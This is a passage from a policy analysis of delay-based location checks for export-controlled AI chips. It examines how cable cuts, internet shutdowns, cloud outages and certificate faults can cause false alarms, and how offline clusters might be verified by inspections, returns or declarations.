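### A chip in Jeddah before and after the Red Sea cuts

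Suppose a data centre in Jeddah holds licensed chips, and a checker has to show that they are not in China. Hicks reports how much RTT increased after the cuts but not the normal RTTs, so the normal values in this table are assumptions, all somewhat above the minimum for a straight fibre. For the two distant landmarks, RTT rises by the 100 to 200 ms that Hicks measured on traffic to Europe.

| Landmark | RTT needed to rule out China | Before the cuts | After the cuts | Status of the chip |
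|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeddah | Under 38 ms | 2 ms, so 200 km | 2 ms, so 200 km | Stays confirmed |
| Riyadh | Under 30 ms | 12 ms, so 1,200 km | 12 ms, so 1,200 km | Stays confirmed |
| Cairo | Under 39 ms | 25 ms, so 2,500 km | 125 to 225 ms, so 12,500 to 22,500 km | Goes from confirmed to unconfirmed |
| Frankfurt | Under 51 ms | 70 ms, so 7,000 km | 170 to 270 ms, so 17,000 to 27,000 km | Unconfirmed throughout |

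The cuts disable only the Cairo landmark. Before them, a circle with a 2,500 km radius around Cairo stops well short of China, which begins nearly 4,000 km away. Afterwards, even the smaller circle contains all of China. Every site on the Saudi coast that depends on Cairo through the same cables would lose confirmation at the same time. The delay margin was only 14 ms, so the 20 to 30 ms measured in West Africa would have exceeded it.

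Messages between the chip and a landmark in Jeddah or Riyadh travel only over land, so a subsea cable cut does not change their RTT unless diverted international traffic congests the line between the two cities. A landmark in Frankfurt could not confirm that the chip is outside China even with every cable intact. China's nearest border is only about 25% farther from Frankfurt than Jeddah is, and cable routes are rarely within 25% of the straight-line distance.

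The largest delays therefore matter less to timing checks than their size suggests, because they occur on intercontinental paths, which are usually too long to confirm a chip's location even without a cut. The landmarks at risk are those a medium distance away. They work on ordinary days, so nobody has a reason to build closer ones. If the checker also had to rule out Iran, which is about 1,300 km from Jeddah at its nearest point, only the Jeddah landmark would work, with or without the cuts.

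The same arithmetic applies to the more recent disruption of a cable between the Philippines and Singapore, reported in Newsbytes.PH's *PH needs more undersea cables, not just faster Internet* (2026). A landmark in Singapore can rule out China only if a reply arrives in under 20 ms, but a reply from Manila, about 2,400 km away, needs at least 24 ms. The Singapore landmark could therefore never have confirmed that a chip in Manila was outside China. A landmark in Manila could have, because China begins about 1,000 km away and the limit would be around 10 ms. The cable break would not have affected that check.

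### Every site at once

Cables tend to break in groups because they lie close together. Ponraj points out in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* that systems that look separate on a map may share a physical route, so one incident can affect several countries. In the Strait of Hormuz, the entrance to the Gulf, all the cables run through Omani waters because of long-standing difficulties with Iran. The Gulf states also have overland cables, but Mauldin doubts that these could carry all the diverted traffic. In March 2026, during hostilities in the region, only one of the five repair ships responsible for the Gulf was inside it.

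In the same conflict, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates at the start of March and damaged a third in Bahrain. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) notes that Amazon was still reporting on 30 April that its Emirati region could not reliably support customers. Chips in a building without power cannot respond to location checks, even from a nearby landmark.

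Estimates of false alarms that treat sites as independent are unreliable when one cause can affect many sites. Suppose an agency watches 50 sites, each of which is unconfirmed on 1% of days. If the failures were independent, ten or more sites would be unconfirmed on the same day less than once in ten billion days. But if all 50 depend on the same cable to reach their landmark, a ship's anchor that cuts it can leave them all unconfirmed at once.

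Even landmarks on different companies' networks may depend on the same cable. *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) proposes a partial test, not yet applied, that compares the shortest RTTs on two supposedly separate paths between the same cities. If the times differ clearly, the paths have different lengths and cannot be the same fibre, but if they match, the paths may either share a fibre or merely run in parallel.

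Simultaneous failure is at least easy to recognise. If forty sites slow down within the same few minutes and so do ordinary devices around them, the cause is almost certainly the network. The agency could then hold back alarms for the affected area and look for chips that fail to recover when their neighbours do. It could not exempt every chip until the cable works again, because a smuggler could use a five-month exemption to move chips. Sites with a working local landmark would not need an exemption.

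An agency can't rely on cable companies to tell it when such an event has begun. Madory complained that operators inform their customers about faults but rarely the public. After cable cuts in the Red Sea in September 2025, Microsoft rerouted traffic and warned Azure users that some of it would be slower (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft warns of latency as Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet*, 2025). Much of the coverage treated the trouble as Microsoft's, but Kentik measured delays at every cloud provider it tracked. A data centre owner who blames a cable may therefore be telling the truth even if no company has announced a fault. The news may also arrive late or without detail. When Pakistan's internet slowed in November 2026, the telecoms authority attributed the problem to submarine cable faults (Combs, *Pakistan internet problems related to subsea cable faults, telecoms authority says*, 2026).

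### When a government turns the internet off

Governments also disconnect networks on purpose, often around elections, protests or exams. On 13 January 2026, two days before a presidential election, Uganda's communications regulator ordered mobile operators to suspend public internet access. Cloudflare (2026) saw traffic from the country stay near zero for four days, and the regulator announced full restoration only on 26 January. In March, traffic from the Republic of Congo disappeared for about 60 hours around its presidential election.

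Local landmarks offer less protection against a shutdown than against a cable cut. During the Ugandan shutdown, domestic traffic at the country's main internet exchange fell from about 72 gigabits per second to 1, so connections within the country failed too. Much of that drop probably came from phone users losing service. A data centre with a private line to a landmark in Kampala might have stayed connected to it, since the order went to mobile operators, but a site that reached the landmark over the public internet could not have relied on its connection.

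Exam shutdowns are shorter and easier to plan around. Sudan imposed ten between 13 and 23 April 2026, each lasting about three and a half hours in the afternoon, and Iraq had three in June of about 90 minutes each. A landmark that measured outside exam hours would still have confirmed that a chip was at its declared location on each of those days. Uganda's shutdown was harder to foresee because its authorities were still denying on 5 January that they planned one.

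Iran's second shutdown of 2026 lasted 88 days, from 28 February until late May. US rules already keep advanced AI chips out of Iran, so the shutdown should not have affected any licensed ones, but how it was carried out matters for other countries. Cloudflare found that Iran's networks kept announcing their internet addresses and that traffic continued at well under 1% of the usual amount. This fits reports that the government filtered traffic and let selected users reach approved sites. A government that wanted to keep its data centres in good standing could add the landmarks to its list of approved sites. The agency would have to ask for this in advance, since a landmark that later moved to a new address would drop off the list.

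Satellite links could carry a check during either a cable cut or a shutdown. Madory estimates that the whole Starlink satellite network may have less capacity than one submarine cable, so it can't replace the cables, but a challenge and a signature contain very little data. Timing is a tighter constraint than capacity. A message that goes up to a satellite 550 km overhead, down to a ground station, and back the same way travels at least 2,200 km, which takes about 7 ms. The landmark would also have to allow 150 km per millisecond instead of 100, as for any radio link, or an honest chip far away could appear to be in the wrong place. For the chip in Jeddah, a landmark beside the ground station there would need a reply in about 25 ms, which leaves 18 ms for every other delay. The owner would also need permission to run the satellite terminal, which a government that has just switched off the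 internet may well refuse.

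## What if the landmark servers or the identity checks fail?

An honest owner's chip can fail a check even when the chip and its network are working perfectly, because of faults in the checking system that the owner doesn't control. Someone has to keep the landmarks running, their clocks reliable and their recorded positions correct. Someone also has to refit any curves used to convert delay into distance, and run the service that validates each chip's certificate, a signed file that ties a key to one particular chip.

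| What fails | What an honest owner sees | Result for the chip |
|---|---|---|
| A landmark server | Connections to it time out, while other internet traffic is normal | Unconfirmed |
| A landmark's clock | Nothing unusual | Unconfirmed if the recorded time is too long, possibly contradicted if it is too short |
| The record of a landmark's position | Nothing unusual | Possibly contradicted |
| A fitted curve | Nothing unusual | Unconfirmed if the curve is too loose, possibly contradicted if it is too tight |
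| The certificate service | Errors for many chips at once, perhaps saying that their identity is invalid | Unconfirmed |

When a clock, a position or a curve is wrong, the owner's logs still show a normal exchange with the landmark. The evidence of the error is in the checker's records, so an owner who disputes a result needs to see the raw timings, the landmark's position on file and the curve used that day.

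A landmark's clock doesn't have to show the correct time of day, because it measures only an interval. Ordinary drift is also harmless, since a clock that runs 0.01% fast adds only 120 metres to a distance bound of 1,200 km. But servers regularly adjust their clocks to match a reference, and if an adjustment set the clock back by 10 ms between the challenge and the reply, the landmark would record a 12 ms RTT as 2 ms. The bound would shrink to 200 km, and a chip in Kuala Lumpur, 300 km from the landmark in Singapore, would appear to be somewhere else. Timing software should instead use the computer's monotonic clock, which never moves backwards.

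A landmark's recorded position becomes wrong when someone moves the server without updating the record. In *Selection of Landmarks for Efficient Active Geolocation*, Cho, Weinberg and colleagues used 780 server-grade RIPE Atlas stations as landmarks. They left out the small devices that volunteers host, largely because volunteers may move them or switch them off without notice. Landmarks can also check one another's positions. If a server recorded as being in Taipei answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur in 2 ms, it is too close to Kuala Lumpur to be in Taipei.

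### Landmarks that disappear together

IAPS proposes renting landmarks from cloud companies, which keeps the network cheap but means that one company's mistake can disable many landmarks at once. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had such a failure in its Northern Virginia region in October 2025, lasting 14 and a half hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two copies of an automatic program were updating the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service. One had fallen behind and replaced the newest list of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old list as out of date, which left the database with no address, and engineers had to fix the address records by hand.

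A landmark already running in Virginia would probably have kept working, because the failure did not affect servers that customers had started before it. But connections through AWS's load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over several servers, failed intermittently for more than eight hours, partly because of a faulty automatic check. New servers entered service before their network settings had arrived, so they failed the check, and the system removed working equipment until engineers switched off the automatic removal.

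Some customers also could not sign in to AWS's management console in regions outside Virginia. Redshift, a database product, could not verify certain users anywhere in the world because a defect made it contact a service in Virginia. A landmark in Singapore could have a similar hidden dependency if, for example, it fetched its list of chips from another region.

Cloudflare's failure of 18 November 2025 was worldwide from the start. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that the company uses to detect automated visitors. The file went out to every machine in the network, exceeded a size limit and crashed the software that routes traffic. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the failure began at 11:20 UTC, that most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 and that everything was working by 17:06. But a later company post, *Code Orange* (2025), gives a duration of only about two hours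 and ten minutes. Landmarks in fifty cities would have the same weakness if they all received a faulty update within a few minutes.

Several failures in 2026 would have disabled landmarks in other ways. On 2 February, Microsoft's Azure cloud had trouble managing servers and giving them identities in several regions. The outage lasted 12 hours and 2 minutes, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)*. Adding capacity did not help, and Singal reports that Microsoft eventually had to take all traffic off the affected service to repair it. On 20 February, a faulty change at Cloudflare withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. The incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes in total (Cloudflare, 2026). A landmark using one of those addresses would have been running normally but unreachable. In July, a maintenance program deleted network routes in Azure's West US region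 and disrupted services for several hours, according to w.media's *Microsoft Azure outage* (2026).

The drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March had by far the longest effect. Cloud companies divide a region into separate sites, called availability zones, so that one can take over if another fails. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes how the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported that six months later Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline and Amazon had given up on recovering the data in one Emirati zone. An agency whose only Gulf landmark was in a disabled zone would have needed a replacement elsewhere in the Gulf.

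### How much redundancy helps

Suppose a site needs any three of five landmarks, and each landmark is down 0.1% of the time, or 8.8 hours a year. If the landmarks fail independently, the check fails only when at least three are down at the same moment. There are ten ways to pick three landmarks out of five, and each trio is down together with probability 0.001³:

chance of failure ≈ 10 × 0.001³ = 1 in 100 million

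If the five landmarks fail independently, the check fails for about a third of a second a year. If they are all at one provider and go down together, it fails for 8.8 hours a year, about 100,000 times as long. Most real arrangements are somewhere in between, but shared faults cause nearly all of the check's downtime even when they are a small part of each landmark's. If a tenth of each landmark's downtime comes from provider-wide faults, the check fails for 53 minutes a year.

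| Where the five landmarks are | Time per year with fewer than three available |
|---|---|
| Five fully independent hosts | 0.3 seconds |
| All at one provider | 8.8 hours |
| Three at one provider, two at another | 8.8 hours |
| Two, two and one at three providers | 95 seconds |

The last three rows assume that each provider's landmarks always fail together. Adding a second provider then doesn't help, because when the provider with three landmarks fails, only two are left. With three providers, at least three landmarks remain if any one provider fails.

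Landmarks in several cities can still fail together if they all depend on one company. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) reports that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure both had failures in 2025 that affected several regions, so customers who had planned to switch to another region probably lost service too. A chip also needs a way to reach the landmarks that still work. Under the IAPS outline, the chip contacts one landmark, which then brings in the others, so a chip that stores only one address can't start the check if that server is down.

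The check doesn't have to require three landmarks, however, because a single fast reply can show that a chip is not in China. Extra landmarks mainly guard against a faulty one, and requiring replies from them too makes it more likely that an honest chip goes unconfirmed.

The agency could at least detect its own outages by keeping a test machine at a known address near each landmark. It could disregard any round of checks in which the test machine also fails, so that a landmark's downtime would not count against the grace period of the chips that depend on it.

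### Attacks on the landmarks

A denial-of-service attack floods a server with so much traffic that it can't answer other requests. A weaker attack can still affect a timing check, because a 40 ms wait in a queue near the landmark adds 4,000 km to the distance bound. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against these attacks as an open research question. IAPS proposes spreading many landmarks over several providers and repeating the measurements, since most attacks last only hours.

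It may take a while to tell an attack from a breakdown. Cloudflare's engineers at first mistook their November failure for an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to go down at the same time.

The checks can also resemble an attack. Cho and colleagues cite a warning that pings from all available landmarks may overwhelm their target. If a site with 10,000 chips answered 20 pings per chip from each of five landmarks, it would receive a million pings per round. If they all arrived within a few minutes, the site's own defences could block the landmarks. Spread over a day, they would average about 12 a second.

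### When a curve is wrong

A fitted curve goes out of date when the network changes. Cho and colleagues found that the shortest RTTs between their stations hardly changed over one day, with a correlation of at least 99.5% between any two hours. They therefore treated a calibration as valid for a day, but noted that delays on long-distance routes typically stay stable for only hours to a few days. IAPS accordingly calls for regular updates.

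A network improvement can harm an honest chip more than a breakdown can. Suppose a checker fits its curve while a cable is broken, and traffic from 900 km away takes 18 ms. The curve then allows 50 km per millisecond. Once the cable is repaired, a chip 900 km away answers in 11 ms. If the checker has not refitted the curve, it places the chip within 550 km, so its circle no longer contains the chip. If routes instead slow down after calibration, the circles only become too large.

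Even an up-to-date curve is sometimes wrong, because the curve IAPS proposes is meant to lie above only about 95% of the measured points. In the other 5% of cases, the true distance is greater than the curve allows. With ten landmarks and independent errors, every circle contains the chip in about 60% of checks (0.95¹⁰). In the other 40%, at least one circle leaves out the chip's true position.

That figure is not a rate of false accusations, because if a circle misses the chip by 20 km, the remaining area may still lie entirely in the right country. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. A data centre with an unusually direct connection will respond faster than the curves predict every time, so repeated measurements would not correct the error.

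Cho and colleagues avoided most such errors by using one speed limit for the whole network, taken from the fastest pair of their stations. The limit was 153 km per millisecond one way, or about 77 km per millisecond of RTT. Their program rejected a claimed country only if a message would have had to exceed this limit just to reach the country's nearest border. An honest host fails this test only if its connection is faster than any in the calibration data. However, the test also accepts many claims it can't confirm.

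### Outvoting a faulty landmark

A checker can also use a method that tolerates some wrong circles. *BFT-PoLoc* (Sheng, Sevani and colleagues, 2024) describes one designed for blockchain networks, where both the machines under test and some of the landmarks may be dishonest. Each landmark converts its fastest reply into a distance. For every compass direction from the claimed location, the checker calculates how far away the machine could be according to each landmark's distance. If it assumes that up to *f* landmarks may be faulty, it discards the *f* smallest values and keeps the next smallest. The machine's uncertainty is the largest of the kept values over all directions, which is the farthest it could be from its claimed location.

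A checker that tolerates three faulty landmarks out of ten maps the area inside at least seven of the circles, while the simple method requires all ten. This protects against both dishonest landmarks and honest ones with tight curves, because both affect the calculation in the same way. At the 5% error rate above, this tolerance makes a large difference.

| Wrong circles tolerated, out of ten | Checks that exclude the true position |
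|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 8.6% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% |

Discarding the smallest distances enlarges the estimated area, so more honest chips go unconfirmed. Outages also count toward the number of values the method can discard, because it treats a missing measurement as a distance of zero. If three of the ten landmarks are down, the method can no longer tolerate a bad delay-to-distance curve.

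Sheng and colleagues tested the system on 450 RIPE Atlas devices in the United States and failed any device whose uncertainty exceeded 1,000 km. Of these honest devices, 5% failed with 450 landmarks, 15% with 37, and 20% with 22. In a chip check, these devices would count as unconfirmed because their circles were too large. Raising the threshold to 1,500 km cut the failure rate to 2% with 450 landmarks, but about 10% of the devices that falsely claimed to be in the United States then passed.

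The same test shows why a checker might still want fitted curves. With 450 landmarks, 95% of the honest devices came in under 1,000 km with the curves that Sheng and colleagues fitted, compared with 67% at the physical limit. Many of the devices were probably on slower connections than a data centre would have, so the gap may be smaller for AI chips.

One rule in the system automatically classed a machine as dishonest if its replies took longer than a maximum delay set from the calibration data. The two machines it flagged were making false claims, but it would also have flagged an honest chip whose traffic had just moved to a longer route after a cable cut.

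### Certificates that expire or can't be checked

In the IAPS design, the chip and the landmark each present a certificate before timing begins, and either certificate can expire. If nobody renews a landmark's certificate, every chip that uses that landmark loses its connection when the certificate expires. If the manufacturer's signing certificate expires, a whole generation of chips could fail at once worldwide. The owner would see an error about an invalid identity, which might look like evidence of tampering.

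Identity services also have ordinary outages. During the October failure, AWS's service for issuing temporary credentials returned errors, and during the November failure, most attempts to log in through Cloudflare's Access product failed. People who were already logged in to Access were unaffected. A chip scheme could similarly let a chip that passes a full identity check keep using the result for a few days.

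Only the timing has to happen live. If the certificate service is down, a landmark could record the challenge, the signed reply and the RTT, then verify the signature once the service is working again. The IAPS design would have to change to allow this, because it puts authentication first. An expired certificate doesn't alter the timing or the key, so the agency could accept a reply provisionally while someone renews the certificate.

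### Microsoft's pirated customers

Windows Genuine Advantage, Microsoft's system for detecting pirated copies of Windows, rejected legitimate copies as pirated for nearly 20 hours on 24 and 25 August 2007, according to Computerworld. BetaNews' *Microsoft* (2007) reports about 12,000 affected users. Someone at Microsoft had installed unfinished code on the live servers without a related change to how they decrypted product keys, so the servers declined valid requests.

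Windows Vista users whose copies were rejected immediately lost some visual effects, a feature that sped up their computers, optional updates and part of their protection against malicious software, although they still received critical security updates, according to Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007). Microsoft expected that removing the faulty code would repair both activation and validation. It did not repair both, and Microsoft lacked the monitoring to notice, eWeek's *Vista Validation Woes Caused* reported. Customers then had to validate their copies again themselves. The Register (2007) recalled a similar failure the year before.

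Microsoft had designed its check to pass every copy of Windows if the servers did not respond. Instead, according to a Microsoft manager quoted by Softpedia, "the trusted source of validations itself responded incorrectly." AWS made the same mistake 18 years later. Its customer support site was designed to ignore a failed response from an account database, but during the October 2025 failure the database returned invalid answers, and the site locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

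A chip scheme that treats missing responses as harmless would still need a defence against wrong answers. Errors would do more harm if penalties were automatic. IAPS suggests that chips could eventually slow down or switch off after failed checks, though only after thorough validation of the system. One bad update to the certificate service might then stop compliant data centres around the world. After its October failure, AWS announced a limit on how much equipment a load balancer may remove when health checks fail. An agency could likewise cap the number of chips its system may penalise in a day, and have a person investigate any sudden rise before more chips are penalised.

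## How can a cluster with no regular internet connection be checked?

Some clusters, meaning groups of linked AI chips, have no regular internet connection because their owners keep them offline or connect them only occasionally. A landmark on the internet can't time a reply from a chip that never connects, so it could never confirm the chip's location. The agency would need other evidence that the chip is at the location on its licence.

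### Who keeps AI chips offline

An air-gapped computer is one that its owner deliberately keeps off the internet. Defence ministries and intelligence agencies do classified work on such machines because attackers have far fewer ways to break in and no easy way to get data out. Some banks and hospitals isolate machines that hold account or patient records. Industrial companies isolate the computers that run power stations and production lines, where an intruder could do physical damage. Governments are also paying for "sovereign" data centres, which keep AI computing under national control. Many of these have internet connections, but some of their customers want a section without one.

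TechNet, a trade association for US technology companies, says that modern data centres frequently operate in secure or air-gapped environments. It gives no figure and opposes the Chip Security Act as drafted, so "frequently" is hard to interpret.

Many clusters that their owners describe as isolated can reach outside networks through one guarded gateway, or connect for a few hours to fetch software updates. These clusters could pass an ordinary timing check if the owner let one kind of message through, but a cluster with no cable leaving the building could not.

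Offline clusters in the United States would probably be unaffected. Representative Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a June version of the Chip Security Act, would not apply to chips inside the country. The hard cases are abroad, such as an allied defence ministry that has bought American chips for classified work.

### Chips that are silent for ordinary reasons

Even a company with good internet access owns some chips that can't respond to a location check on a given day. The documents in the first two rows below are among those Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors compare with the export licence. The other rows are suggestions for what an owner could offer.

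| Why the chip is silent | What the owner could show |
|---|---|
| In transit | Carrier's tracking data, air waybill or bill of lading |
| In a warehouse | Receiving report and inventory log |
| Held as a spare, or switched off | Inventory log, or the chip itself, switched on at the agency's request |
| Under repair | Return record from the manufacturer or server maker |
| Scrapped | Receipt from whoever took the chip in or destroyed it |

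Forgers can produce any of these papers, and Avellar and Grunewald rate documentation checks as useful mainly against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

The number of chips in storage can be very large. Crawford (2026), in *Where Are the Chips Now?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. A timing check could not have located them or detected whether some had left.

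Repairs account for far fewer silent chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips per year because of hardware and memory failures. That is fewer than five chips a year, so one or two more failures would have changed the rate noticeably. Newer chips may fail more or less often. At that rate, the owner of a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If each broken chip were out of service for four weeks, three or four would be silent on an average day.

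The same rate limits how many chips a dishonest owner could pass off as broken. If 45 failures a year are normal, the total would rarely exceed 65 by chance, so an owner who reported 300 would stand out. An owner could still divert a small number of chips each year without standing out, for example by reporting 60 failures.

Scrapped chips are the hardest to check because they never respond again. An unsigned design outline that builds on the IAPS proposal would require owners to report events such as resale and decommissioning, so that a chip can't disappear without a record. These reports rely on the owner's honesty unless someone else receives the chip. When a chip fails under warranty, the manufacturer usually takes it back and can confirm the report.

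### Why silence is hard to judge

A smuggler can make a diverted chip look air-gapped by never connecting it to the internet, and loses little by doing so because a training run inside one building doesn't need a connection. If the agency excuses missing responses from anyone who claims to be offline, the timing check will catch only smugglers who connect their chips anyway. But treating missing responses as diversion would fail every lawful offline site.

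The early proposal from IAPS leans towards treating chips as suspicious, even if they have never reported. It also mentions "region locking", which would disable a chip whose location the regulator can't verify. Printer makers already do something similar with ink cartridges. Region locking would shut down every air-gapped cluster it covered, wherever the cluster was.

Shipping has a similar problem. Large ships on international voyages must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position. The signals can disappear for innocent reasons, such as when equipment fails, satellites miss transmissions in crowded waters, or a captain switches the transmitter off where pirates could use it to find the ship. Crews that fish illegally or carry sanctioned oil also switch it off.

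Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels*, tried to separate deliberate gaps from technical ones. They looked at long gaps that began far from shore, in waters where satellites normally received signals well, so poor reception was an unlikely explanation. They identified more than 55,000 suspected cases of deliberate switching-off between 2017 and 2019, which hid up to 6% of the fishing activity they studied. Many of these gaps occurred near the edges of national fishing zones and near places where vessels transfer their catch, which fits illegal fishing. Others fitted a wish to hide from pirates or competitors, so even a deliberate gap may be innocent.

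Part of this method would work for chips, because an agency can compare a chip that stops responding with its neighbours, as it could after a cable cut. But an air-gapped chip has never responded, so the agency has no change to notice. Ships also have to enter a port eventually, where officials can see them, but a chip can run for years in one room.

A workable rule would exempt offline chips from the timing check but still require their owner to show where they are. Before the chips shipped, the owner would declare the site offline and agree to provide another form of evidence of the chips' location. A declaration made after a chip stops responding would be much less credible. BIS has a partial model for this in its Data Center Validated End User programme. Avellar and Grunewald note that foreign data centres approved in advance under the programme must keep inventory logs and report twice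 a year.

### Connecting briefly, or bringing the landmark inside

Some isolated sites can tolerate a short connection at an agreed time, perhaps one evening every three months. Each chip would need only one fast reply. Even if 10,000 chips answered 20 challenges each, and the site sent 50 replies a second, it would finish in a little over an hour and could then disconnect.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar schedule for a different purpose. A second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with each AI chip, would block the chip from working unless the processor received a firmware update at regular intervals, for example every three months. An owner who had to update every chip four times a year could run a timing check on the same day.

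Checking chips only during connection windows leaves their location between windows unknown. A chip that answers on 1 January and again on 1 April could have spent February in China, although moving thousands of chips back for each quarterly check would be expensive and risky. A broken cable or failed landmark on the chosen evening would also leave the whole site unconfirmed for another three months, unless the rules allowed a second attempt.

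For a site that can't connect at all, the agency could place a trusted landmark inside the building. Petrie and colleagues note that a landmark very close to a chip can locate it very precisely. If the landmark received a signed reply in 0.05 ms, the chip would have to be within 5 km, and no cable cut or rerouted traffic could affect the result. This assumes the chip can sign almost instantly.

The timing would then show only that the chips were near the device. If the owner shipped the device to China along with the chips, the readings would stay the same. The device therefore needs its own proof of location, such as seals that reveal whether anyone has moved it, or a satellite receiver.

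One advantage of satellite positioning at an isolated site is that the receiver doesn't have to send anything. But IAPS warns that ordinary GPS signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and that someone can fake them with equipment costing about $200. O'Gara and colleagues point to satellite services whose signals are harder to forge, such as an authenticated version of Europe's Galileo. Owners would probably have to install antennas, and might need a secure clock near the chips to guard against someone replaying an old signal. Someone, perhaps an inspector visiting a few times a year, would also have to collect the readings.

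One device could cover a whole cluster if the chips could prove that they were all together. Petrie and colleagues describe how an operator might show that every chip bought for a data centre is currently on the same network. The agency would then need to locate the group only once. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Onni Aarne, one of Petrie's co-authors, has suggested linking such proofs with tamper-evident cameras and building entry logs, so that outsiders can check a data centre's physical state as well as its software. The sealed enclosures are still a proposal, and Huizenga's amendment does not direct the government to mandate any location mechanism that requires physical changes to hardware. Chips already in use would have to rely on simpler methods.

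### Sending an inspector

Inspectors can check the cluster in person, without a network connection. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the owner first sends the export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. The inspectors then compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the list, test whether the equipment runs, look for altered labels and take photographs. They need to do more than read labels because, in the alleged Super Micro fraud, prosecutors say the replicas carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. Prosecutors also say that one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm.

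Attestation would be harder for a forger to defeat. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming them with a cryptographic signature from a chip that is switched on. The inspector could bring a fresh random number on a laptop, have the chip sign it, and check the signature against the manufacturer's records after leaving. A replica would fail this check, and so would a genuine chip that belonged to somebody else.

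Nor does the inspector have to test every chip. If 5% of the chips on the list are missing, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them:

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

If only 1% of the chips are missing, the sample has to be about 300. These numbers are nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 100,000. It is harder to get a reliable list to sample from. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS's licence and export records cover what companies have shipped over the years, not what a site has now, and general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs.

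Laiba Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, points out that the Chip Security Act provides for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Signatures would expose replicas in the racks, but an owner with a month's warning might be able to bring diverted chips back. Surprise visits are hardest to arrange where they are most needed, because a classified facility may take weeks to clear a visitor.

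For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Feldgoise and two colleagues judged five categories of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing checks met all four criteria. The CSET team prefers timing checks because they cost less, but only inspections are possible at a site that can't connect.

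An agency could also check a site's electricity use, which needs no access to the computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing a data centre's expected power draw, given its declared chips, with its actual draw. The comparison is meant to find undeclared chips, but it might also reveal missing ones. Ten thousand H100s at full load draw about 7 megawatts, so an agency would have reason to question a site that declared that many but never drew more than 2. The test is crude, however. If 5% of the chips were gone, the site would draw 0.35 megawatts less, which ordinary changes in workload would hide, and a site full of idle chips might look almost empty.

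### Cameras and returned chips

Checking a cluster by video costs less than visiting it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors nuclear material with cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar system for AI chips, in which each camera has a built-in cryptographic identity and is visible to at least one other camera. Where fixed cameras are not possible, an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code.

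AI-generated video could show a compliant data centre that doesn't exist. Unscripted instructions from the inspector make that harder, but CSET concluded that video inspections were not secure enough. Live video also requires a connection. The cameras could use a line separate from the cluster, or store their recordings for an inspector to collect, but many defence sites would refuse to allow a foreign government's cameras in the room.

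Avellar and Grunewald also discuss random returns, in which BIS picks serial numbers and the owner has to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. Meeting the short deadline is meant to show that a chip was already in the country. Staff would check the chips and send them back. BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, since data centres already swap out failed chips.

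Some equipment would be harder to send away for checking. In Nvidia's newest rack-sized systems, several chips share a liquid-cooled tray, so an owner might have to send the whole tray. A military user might have to destroy any part that had handled classified data rather than let it leave.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of returns as high, while CSET found that mail-in inspections fell short on security. Both acknowledge problems with the method, and much depends on how embassy staff check the chips. Someone could put the right serial number on the wrong chip, but staff would notice if they switched the chip on and had it sign a challenge. They could not tell whether it had come from the licensed site or on a four-hour flight from southern China, although a smuggler would have to get it through customs at a day's notice.

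Returning chips for checking is also less likely than an inspection to reveal missing ones, because owners will tolerate sending back only a few at a time. If 5% of a site's chips are missing, a request for five chips has a 23% chance of including at least one of them. Four such requests in a year would raise the chance to 64%.

### A trusted operator's word

The agency could also rely on a written declaration from the company that runs the site. This would disrupt an isolated cluster the least, since only paper has to enter or leave the building. A declaration suits an American cloud company that operates an isolated data centre for a foreign government, because US courts can easily act against the company and it has a large business to lose.

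Huizenga's amendment calls these declarations attestations, but they are unrelated to a chip's cryptographic proof of identity. They must come from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another organisation that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable. The US company or its subsidiaries must also show that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. An earlier U.S. House draft accepted declarations only from US companies and their subsidiaries, and mentioned control and operation but not repair or disposal. Adding repair and disposal closes a gap, because nobody expects to see a chip again after it leaves for repair or scrap.

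A hospital or defence ministry that runs its own cluster could use this route only if the Secretary judged it reliable. American ownership does not guarantee reliability either. The men accused in the Super Micro case included an executive and another senior employee of an American server maker.

### What the bill would allow

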